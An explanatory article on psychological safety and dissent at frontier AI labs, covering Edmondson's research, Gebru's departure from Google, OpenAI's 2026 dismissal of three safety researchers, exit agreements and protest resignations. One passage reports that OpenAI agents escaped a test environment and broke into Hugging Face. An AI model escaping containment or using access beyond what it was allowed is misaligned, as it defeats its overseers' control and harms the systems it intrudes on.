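# Psychological safety and internal dissent at frontier AI labs

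## What psychological safety means and what it leaves out

Psychological safety is a group's shared belief that people will not be punished for speaking up about errors, doubts or disagreement. "Safety" here means the speaker's safety, which causes some confusion in discussions of artificial intelligence, where the word usually means preventing harm from the models.

Psychological safety matters at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), because much of what is known about a model before its release is known only to the people who build and test it. If they keep a worry to themselves, their managers may learn of it too late and the public may never learn of it. Disputes over how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic treat critics on their own staff go back to 2020. The founding research on speaking up comes from more ordinary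 workplaces, so it helps to know what that research measured before applying it to resignations from AI labs.

### The hospital study of 1996

Amy Edmondson, the Harvard researcher most closely linked with psychological safety, came to the concept through an unexpected result. In the early 1990s she joined a study of drug errors in hospitals, expecting better-led units to have fewer errors, but found that they had more.

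Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper of the same name, describes a study of eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. Nurses, physicians and pharmacists separately filled in a survey about their unit, and 159 of the 289 replied. Detected errors, which included both preventable harm and near misses, ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Units whose members rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error counts, with a correlation of .74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

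Edmondson checked whether the better-led units had higher detected error rates because their patients were sicker, but adjusting for that made the pattern slightly stronger. Her explanation was that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. A note in the paper supports this explanation. The manager's coaching correlated .79 with errors that came to light only because somebody volunteered them. Its correlation with errors that chart review also found was .31, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, watched the units at work and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely followed the order of the error counts, with one unit out of place.

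The study covered only eight units, and the survey's score for willingness to report correlated .55 with detected errors, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also conceded that her data could not separate actual errors from detected ones, so the study cannot show whether the open units were more careful, less careful or about the same. Still, a count of reports depends on people's willingness to report as well as the number of errors. The highest unit's count was ten times the lowest's, and the counts alone cannot show how much of that gap came from errors and how much from candour. Similarly, an organisation's empty complaints file may reflect unwillingness to complain rather than a lack of problems.

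### The furniture company study of 1999

The 1996 paper never used the term "psychological safety". *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) gave the standard definition, a shared belief "that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Interpersonal risks include admitting a mistake or asking for help, which may make a person look incompetent to whoever decides on promotions and raises.

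This time Edmondson studied an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She sat in on team meetings and interviewed staff, then asked every member of 53 teams to complete a survey. She got answers from 427 people in 51 of the teams. Two or three managers outside each team also rated its work. The survey measured psychological safety with seven statements, which respondents marked from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". One is "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", and agreeing with it lowers the score. Another is "It is safe to take a risk on this team."

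Members of the same team gave similar answers, and teams differed from each other, so she could treat the belief as a property of the team rather than of its individual members. She then found that teams with more psychological safety showed more of what she calls learning behaviour: seeking feedback, asking for help, talking about errors and experimenting. Psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in learning behaviour as members described it, and 35 per cent as outside managers rated it. The lower figure is more convincing, because members filled in both scales in one sitting and a contented team would tend to score itself well on everything. When she added the team leader's coaching, the team's resources and its confidence in its own ability to the analysis, psychological safety was the only one of the four that still predicted learning behaviour. Learning behaviour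 in turn predicted how well outside managers thought the team performed.

The interviews illustrate psychological safety better than the regressions do. Members of a team that stained furniture said they now thanked colleagues further down the production line for pointing out drips on a part, and fixed the drips. Under an earlier leader, they had looked for something to hold against whoever complained. A long-serving member of a team that produced brochures said the leader did not "want to know if things aren't going well". Another member complained, "People are leaving, but none of the problems get addressed." That team scored 3.9 out of 7 on psychological safety, while two other teams in the same company with the same general task scored 5.0 and 5.9.

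Edmondson acknowledged the study's limits. She surveyed the teams at one point in time in one company, so the study cannot show that psychological safety causes learning. Fifty-one teams is a small sample for this kind of statistical analysis, and the data could not conclusively distinguish psychological safety from trust.

### Project Aristotle

Google made psychological safety famous in the technology industry through Project Aristotle, its research into what makes a team effective. University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations* quotes a 2016 New York Times Magazine article in which the researchers come across the concept in academic papers and everything "suddenly fell into place". So the researchers may have adopted the concept to explain patterns they were already seeing, which is weaker support for it than a successful prediction.

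Google's *Understand team effectiveness* (2015) outlines a study of 180 teams, 115 in engineering and 65 in sales, which executives helped to pick to include both high and low performers. The researchers measured effectiveness by ratings from executives, team leaders and team members, and by sales against quarterly quota. They interviewed leaders, drew on over 250 items from existing staff surveys and ran more than 35 statistical models on hundreds of variables, looking for factors that mattered consistently across different outcomes and kinds of team. They found five, of which psychological safety ranked first. The others were dependability, structure and clarity, meaning, and impact. Seniority, team size and members' individual performance were not significantly related to effectiveness.

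The account gives the ranking but no effect sizes or model results, so a reader cannot tell how far ahead psychological safety came, or how the researchers guarded against the chance findings that turn up when people test hundreds of variables. One of the four measures of effectiveness, team members' ratings of their own team, is also a little circular. Members told the researchers that culture was the most important part of effectiveness, so those who liked their team's culture would presumably rate the team as effective too. The executives' ratings don't have this problem, and Google reports that executives rated people on teams with a stronger culture as effective twice as often.

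Even taken at face value, Project Aristotle's result is about how well teams sell and ship products. The project did not measure whether teams noticed that their product could hurt someone.

### What the term does not cover

As the term "psychological safety" has become popular, people have come to use it more loosely. Edmondson and Kerrissey (2025), in *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*, list six common misunderstandings, starting with the idea that it means being nice. Edmondson had already warned in 1999 that disagreeing can be hard in a close-knit group because nobody wants to spoil the mood. The 2025 article's example, according to Psych Safety, is President Kennedy's advisers, who kept their doubts about the Bay of Pigs invasion to themselves in 1961. Before the Cuban Missile Crisis the next year, Kennedy changed the procedure to make advisers voice their doubts, which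 surely made the meetings less comfortable.

Psychological safety does not guarantee job security either. When Google laid off staff in 2023, some employees called the layoffs a breach of psychological safety. Edmondson and Kerrissey disagree. According to Psych Safety, they argue that psychological safety existed because an employee criticised the layoffs to senior leaders at a company meeting. Both disclosed paid consulting work for Google. Their inference seems weak, because Edmondson defines psychological safety as a shared belief, and one person's willingness to speak reveals little about what everyone else believed. What happened to that employee afterwards would be better evidence. Their claim that leaders can discipline people for bullying or unethical conduct without damaging psychological safety is more convincing. A dismissal therefore reveals little about psychological safety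 unless the reason for it is known.

Safety culture, as distinct from psychological safety, means the habits and priorities that decide how much weight an organisation gives to preventing harm. Either can exist without the other. A team may argue freely about everything and still care mostly about shipping, and a company may spend heavily on preventing harm while some of its safety staff are afraid of their own manager. Psychological safety also applies at a smaller scale. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes Edmondson's subject as the surfacing of errors in small work groups, and the three brochure teams show how much such groups can differ within the same organisation. A former employee's account of a lab may therefore be accurate only for the part they worked in.

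Psychological safety also differs from legal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a formal internal channel, to an authority or to the public. Legal protection gives whistleblowers a remedy if their employer retaliates, while psychological safety concerns what people expect to happen if they speak up. Someone can have a good legal case and still expect to lose two years and a career over it. In 2024 Rhode Island legislators considered a Workplace Psychological Safety Act, which would have let employees sue over psychological safety. Edmondson and Kerrissey doubted that a statute could create it. *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, quotes them as saying that it is "built in a group, interaction by interaction". Their argument is about how psychological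 safety develops, and it does not weaken the case for protecting whistleblowers.

The gap that matters most at an AI lab is between raising a concern and having it acted on. None of the seven statements in the 1999 survey covers whether raising a problem led to any change. Edmondson expected people to speak up more if they believed their team could use the information well, but she found only mixed support for this. The staining team could fix its own drips, whereas a lab researcher who thinks a model is not ready usually has to persuade somebody several levels up.

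### Three questions about dissent

Suppose a researcher at a lab objects to a launch date because she thinks the testing is unfinished. Her manager sincerely thanks her, the company launches on the planned day, and she suffers no consequences for objecting. This is a success by Edmondson's definition, and colleagues who watched will be more willing to speak up next time. Whether it was a success for anyone else depends on whether the company weighed her objection and had good reasons to go ahead, or had already fixed the date and was just being polite. An outsider sees only the launch and can't distinguish it from one at a lab where nobody dared to object.

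This raises three questions that must be answered separately: whether staff can speak up without penalty, whether speaking up changes decisions, and whether outsiders can tell if either is true.

People involved in disputes at the labs rarely use Edmondson's vocabulary. Google used the term "psychological safety" for its own teams, and some of its staff used it about the layoffs. EA Crux Project, an unsigned wiki and so a weak source, lists psychological safety as one ingredient of safety culture at AI labs and defines it as the ability to raise concerns without retaliation. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, spoke of safety culture. After the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020, her colleagues wrote a letter, quoted in Fortune (2020), accusing the company of a decision to "fire and retaliate" and saying they had lost trust in a vice president.

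Retaliation means treating an employee worse because they raised a concern. It happens to one person, whereas psychological safety is a belief held by the rest of the group. The chilling effect links the two when colleagues who saw what happened to someone who spoke up stay silent themselves. An accusation of retaliation is therefore relevant to psychological safety, but even a proven case does not show how many people stayed silent as a result.

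The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" also bears on the third question. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that current and former OpenAI employees signed it, along with one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. About half of them signed anonymously. Some presumably feared a penalty, but their anonymity doesn't show whether that fear was justified.

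## Dismissals after dissent: Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2026

When a critic loses their job and the two sides disagree about why, it is hard to tell whether staff can speak without penalty. Google said in 2020 that Timnit Gebru had resigned, but she says it fired her. OpenAI said in 2026 that three safety researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, but they say that was a pretext.

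### Timnit Gebru and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and was known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software often misidentified dark-skinned women. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and several others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* describes the four risks in the draft. Training large language models takes a lot of energy and money. Their training data is too big for anyone to check for racist or abusive text. They draw effort away from research on models that might understand language, and their fluent output can fool people.

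Google had a commercial interest in the subject because one of these models, BERT, supported its search engine. Still, the paper contained no new experiments, and Language Log's 2021 post *Stochastic parrots*, which quotes Wired's reconstruction of the dispute, calls the paper bland. According to Wired, Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the paper that October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it.

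Gebru described what happened next in an email to colleagues, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before writing it. In November her manager's manager called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the 27th or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and what she could change. Her manager was allowed to read her a confidential document of criticisms but not to tell her who had written it. She answered the criticisms in detail and got another order to retract the paper.

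Gebru then set conditions for staying. According to Dean, she said she would leave and work on an end date unless she received the names of everyone he and a fellow executive had consulted, along with their exact feedback. She also emailed an internal list for women and allies, accusing Google of silencing her and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference".

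On 2 December Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. Dean told staff that the company accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru says she never resigned. She had asked to negotiate her last day when she returned from vacation, and Google cut off her email account before she got back.

In his message, which Platformer also published, Dean defended the review. He wrote that Google required two weeks for it, but the authors shared the paper a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said the reviewers then found that it left out relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient and less biased. But the draft had 128 references and discussed some of the work that Dean said was missing. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the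 quality of the literature review".

The reviewers may also have been afraid. According to Wired, Google said managers withheld details because they feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company. A commenter on Language Log, who claimed no inside knowledge, argued that colleagues with technical objections feared accusations of racism or sexism. If so, anonymity made it safer for them to criticise the paper but prevented Gebru from arguing with them.

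Google's account of Gebru's departure is confusing. Gebru said her managers ended her employment at once because her email was "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). In his message, Dean treated her departure as a resignation over the paper. The two accounts are compatible if Google took her conditions as an offer to resign and used the email as its reason to skip the notice period. But in that case Google penalised her for the email, at least by making her leave sooner.

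Colleagues protested in an open letter. Kahn reported that more than 1,400 people had signed by the morning of 4 December, nearly 600 of them Google employees. An MIT Technology Review article updated on 7 December put the count at more than 1,400 Google staff and 1,900 other supporters. Both counts could be right if people were still signing. The signatories wanted Dean and the others involved to explain to the ethics team how they had rejected the paper, and Google to explain itself to the public.

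In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru and worked on the paper. It accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. That month it announced changes to its research review and to how it handled sensitive departures. The paper came out in 2021 under four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

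In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on arguments that its models are safe.

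All three voiced worries publicly that September. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans above ten per cent, and Wang warned against rushing towards AI that improves itself. Korbak wrote on 11 September, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

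On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired them. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Tech Times UK found no report linking the dismissals to their public comments.

The three give different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that when she opened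 a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's safety and oversight bodies. They deny leaking the material for a September article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their work, which included getting companies to agree limits on such designs. They write that Balesni had discussed that work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything outside. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI had never raised with them.

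Their main complaint is about how the firings have affected people still at OpenAI. They write that the company's messages about the firings have made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, no one can be sure what is allowed. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They do not ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into the dismissals.

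OpenAI defended the dismissals but gave little detail. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken. On 9 October the company defended its decision again and, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

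On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that OpenAI is said to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages might mean that someone was hiding a leak, but many people use them out of habit.

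They also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If that is right, the two employees were able to speak up, but their warning did not change the decision.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. By his account, as summarised in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier written a memo warning that the company needed to protect its secrets better from espionage. He shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. If his account is accurate, the warning is stronger evidence than the dismissal that OpenAI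 penalised him for speaking up, because the company tied the warning directly to the memo.

### From a dismissal to low psychological safety

Critics often treat a dismissal as proof that staff are afraid to speak. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. An employee voiced a concern or disagreement.
2. The company dismissed the employee for voicing it.
3. Colleagues know this, or believe it.
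4. Colleagues therefore expect punishment if they speak up themselves.

Gebru clearly voiced disagreement, but she did so in a paper, a set of conditions and an email telling colleagues to stop work that the company wanted done. A manager could object to any of these without objecting to criticism itself. The OpenAI researchers' public posts were plainly dissent, but nobody outside the company knows whether what the researchers told outside groups was dissent, ordinary business or a leak.

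The claim that the company acted because of the dissent is the hardest to establish. Timing makes it plausible in both cases, since Google acted within days of Gebru's email and OpenAI within weeks of the researchers' posts. But timing is weak evidence at a company where many people dissent. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in 2026 for slower development of frontier AI, so if OpenAI had set out to dismiss dissenters in general, it would have had many more people to dismiss. It could still have dismissed a few as a warning to the rest, or because of their outside contacts rather than their opinions.

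The evidence about what colleagues believed is mixed. Nearly 600 Google employees spoke up by signing a protest within two days of Gebru's announcement. But Bender, who had tenure at a university and spoke freely herself, asked MIT Technology Review not to name her co-authors at Google, for fear of repercussions. She also worried about "a chilling effect" on later research into AI ethics, much of which was done at large technology companies.

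At OpenAI, the evidence of fear among staff comes mainly from the three people it fired. They presumably still talk to their former colleagues, but they have an obvious interest in making that claim. They also describe a culture that was open until the week they left. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of more advanced AI. An anonymous survey of current staff would be better evidence than either account, particularly if OpenAI had run the same survey before the dismissals.

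### The case for enforcing confidentiality

An employer can reply that a lab must protect its secrets, no matter who breaks the rules. Details of how a frontier model works are very valuable to competitors and foreign governments. If public criticism shielded people from discipline, anyone who expected to be caught leaking could post a complaint first. Weak enforcement might also harm dissent, because a company that cannot trust its safety staff with sensitive information would probably show them less of it and have less reason to let outside evaluators in.

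The law gives this reply some support. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company. It does not protect those who go to the press or private third parties, and he thinks it probably should not. He added that this did not make the firings right and that he would withhold judgment until more was known (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

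Critics answer that OpenAI had invited the outsiders in. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out that Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September. By itself this is a weak objection, because a company can give evaluators access without permitting every employee to hand them documents. The objection is stronger in Korbak's case, because talking to METR was his job. OpenAI would need to show that he went beyond what the job allowed, and that he could have known he was doing so.

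OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers disagree, saying that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Dated copies of the rules in force that summer would do much to resolve this dispute. They would be less useful for assessing Wang's account, which concerns an inbox at OpenAI, not outside evaluators.

Confidentiality does little to support Google's case against Gebru. Dean criticised the paper's scholarship and late submission but never alleged that it disclosed a secret. His best argument is that a company may set standards for research published under its name and may reject an ultimatum. That seems reasonable as a general rule, but it does not explain why Google would not let Gebru discuss the objections with the people who had raised them.

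### Evidence that could separate the accounts

The most useful evidence would be how each company treated people who did the same thing without having criticised it. OpenAI could count the employees who used disappearing messages with outside researchers, or who kept access to an inbox they no longer needed, and check what happened to them. Retaliation would be much more likely if it warned the others and fired only these three, while its own account would be more credible if it routinely dismissed people for the same breaches. Google could have checked how often authors submitted papers at a day's notice, and how often it ordered them to retract those papers. Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors, but that figure doesn't show how many were submitted late.

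It also matters whether the stated reasons stay the same. OpenAI has consistently cited sensitive information in public, but that phrase is broad enough to cover both a leak to a competitor and a misdirected email. The specific reasons come only from the people it fired, and they fit awkwardly with what the company told reporters. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over METR, whereas Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, found that OpenAI did not link the firings to its communication with METR. The reason may have changed, OpenAI may have given Korbak only part of it, or he may remember only part of it. If OpenAI had given its reasons in writing when it fired them, some of these explanations could be ruled out.

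An independent inquiry could examine both kinds of evidence without publishing secrets. The investigator would need the company's files, the freedom to interview current staff in private, and permission to publish findings even if the company disliked them. OpenAI conducted its "thorough investigation" itself, and by 11 October Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either side's account. Without such a review, I would not treat either the alleged misconduct or the alleged retaliation as established.

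### How a justified dismissal can silence colleagues

Even if OpenAI was right and all three researchers broke clear rules, their colleagues may still stop voicing criticism. They know that three people who had criticised the company are gone, but they cannot see the evidence and hear about the reasons only through rumours, a brief memo and the three themselves.

A researcher at OpenAI might think it four times as likely that Korbak broke a real rule as that the company punished him for candour. She would trust her employer more than most critics do, but she would still see a one in five chance that candour with METR can end a career, and she would risk nothing by keeping quiet. She would probably keep a small doubt about a test result to herself, even though people often find large problems by following up small doubts.

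A vague rule discourages more conversation than a specific one. If an employee knew that OpenAI had fired Korbak for, say, sending a description of a model's design to someone without clearance, she could avoid doing that and still talk to METR about everything else. If she is told only that he mishandled sensitive information, she has to avoid anything that might count, which rules out a lot of conversation that the company says it wants. Wang described the fear as "you could be next, without being told why."

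A company can reduce the damage by telling staff what kind of conduct it punished, which written rule it applied and what remains allowed. It may have good reasons not to say, such as employees' privacy or a possible lawsuit. Privacy is a weaker reason here, because the three have discussed their dismissals in public. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns, which it could do without publishing anything.

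## Resignations and public warnings, from Jan Leike to Jacob Coxon

Protest resignations are easier to interpret than dismissals because both sides at least agree about who ended the employment. People who resign often say they argued for something and lost. Their accounts are some of the best evidence on whether speaking up changes a lab's decisions.

### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

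In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It publicly promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. Both announced their departures in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

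Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some ...". He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

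*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. The sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour, and then took him back. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

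OpenAI never specified a schedule for its promise, so whether it had broken the promise by May 2024 depends on which schedule is assumed. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the total in the fourth year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent. That could just about fit the slowest schedule, but OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, before the larger share would have been due.

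Leike describes being heard and overruled, which is different from being afraid to speak. He argued with OpenAI's leadership for a long time, and senior executives received his team's requests and refused them. He might have given OpenAI a good score on Edmondson's survey and still have resigned for the same reasons.

Some of his colleagues were more afraid and would speak to Kahn only anonymously, because they worried about losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. According to the Sun Journal, three people said that members of the safety team felt pressure that spring to rush safety tests of a new model, GPT-4 Omni, to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. They also withheld their names for fear of retaliation. But fear of talking to a reporter is weaker evidence of low psychological safety than fear of talking to a manager, since many companies would punish an employee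 for leaking.

In his first reply, which 10News quotes, Altman agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do". The next day he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer answer. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they wrote that they did not yet know when they would reach their "safety bar for releases", and that it was fine if this delayed products. Kahn adds that they planned to put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

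This is a disagreement about research strategy, and a company can overrule a team leader on strategy without neglecting safety. But the disagreement doesn't explain why OpenAI announced a figure and then refused requests from a team that was far below that figure. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The fear of losing shares came from the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. According to a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox, published the same week and quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it included a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company or even admit that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which for many people were probably worth millions of dollars.

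The agreement came to light after Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had complained of a chilling effect on publishing, refused to sign it and said so publicly. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports that he risked nearly $2 million.

Altman apologised on 18 May in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he "did not know this was happening". Days later Vox published leaked documents which, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. His signature does not prove that he had read or remembered the clause. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic,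 said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices and his involvement in them (Fortune, 2025).

On 22 May Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing promises not to criticise it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception probably matters most for senior people, who are most likely to have negotiated mutual terms. Piper had also reported that when some staff objected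 to the threat to cancel their shares, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from future share sales instead, which a promise not to cancel shares does not rule out.

Not everyone who signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement felt silenced by it. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum thread where former staff stated whether they were free to speak, one wrote that they had signed but thought a strict reading was too absurd to be what OpenAI meant, and that it had never occurred to them that the company could take back their shares. Others may have read the same terms and kept quiet for years. Signers were not allowed to mention the agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because they were content or because they had been silenced.

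### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement agreements too, though on milder terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

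McCandlish also wrote that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden this, and that Anthropic had since released them from it. McCandlish then said the company was not denying that it had used confidential agreements, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

Someone who refused Anthropic's terms would have given up severance pay, which is usually worth much less than years of earned shares, so the pressure to sign was weaker than at OpenAI. As at OpenAI, the secrecy kept outsiders from knowing which former staff could speak freely. Anthropic disclosed its practice only after the OpenAI scandal, when people on the forum were already asking about it.

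### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo's refusal brought together the 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold vested benefits from people who criticise it.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
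3. It will support "a culture of open criticism" and let current and former staff raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with those bodies.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The third principle makes an allowance for trade secrets, as TechRepublic notes, and the fourth would be hard for any company to accept if "confidential" covered everything. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, tries to separate trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential material, such as internal discussions or details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage. On this view, a description of a model's design would be a trade secret, but a record of managers ignoring a warning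 would not. Some cases would still be hard to classify, because a good explanation of why a model is dangerous may include details of how it works.

Three of the principles concern whether people are allowed to speak or are penalized for it. None requires a company to change a decision, or even to answer the person who objected. The signatories relied on outsiders for that. Saunders writes that the principles should let people deal with concerns without trusting the company alone to handle them. A board or regulator that has the facts can overrule the managers who rejected the warning, if it has the power and is willing to use it.

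### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates Coxon's posts on X to Monday the 7th. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) dates them to late Tuesday the 8th, and other reports also say Tuesday.

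Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understand the danger well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no competitor would be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, not fake. He also argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

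He had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about the future, because he believed a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". His account is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was already doing so. He still held shares in OpenAI when he criticised that company. Under the exit terms OpenAI used before May 2024, he could have lost those shares for criticising it.

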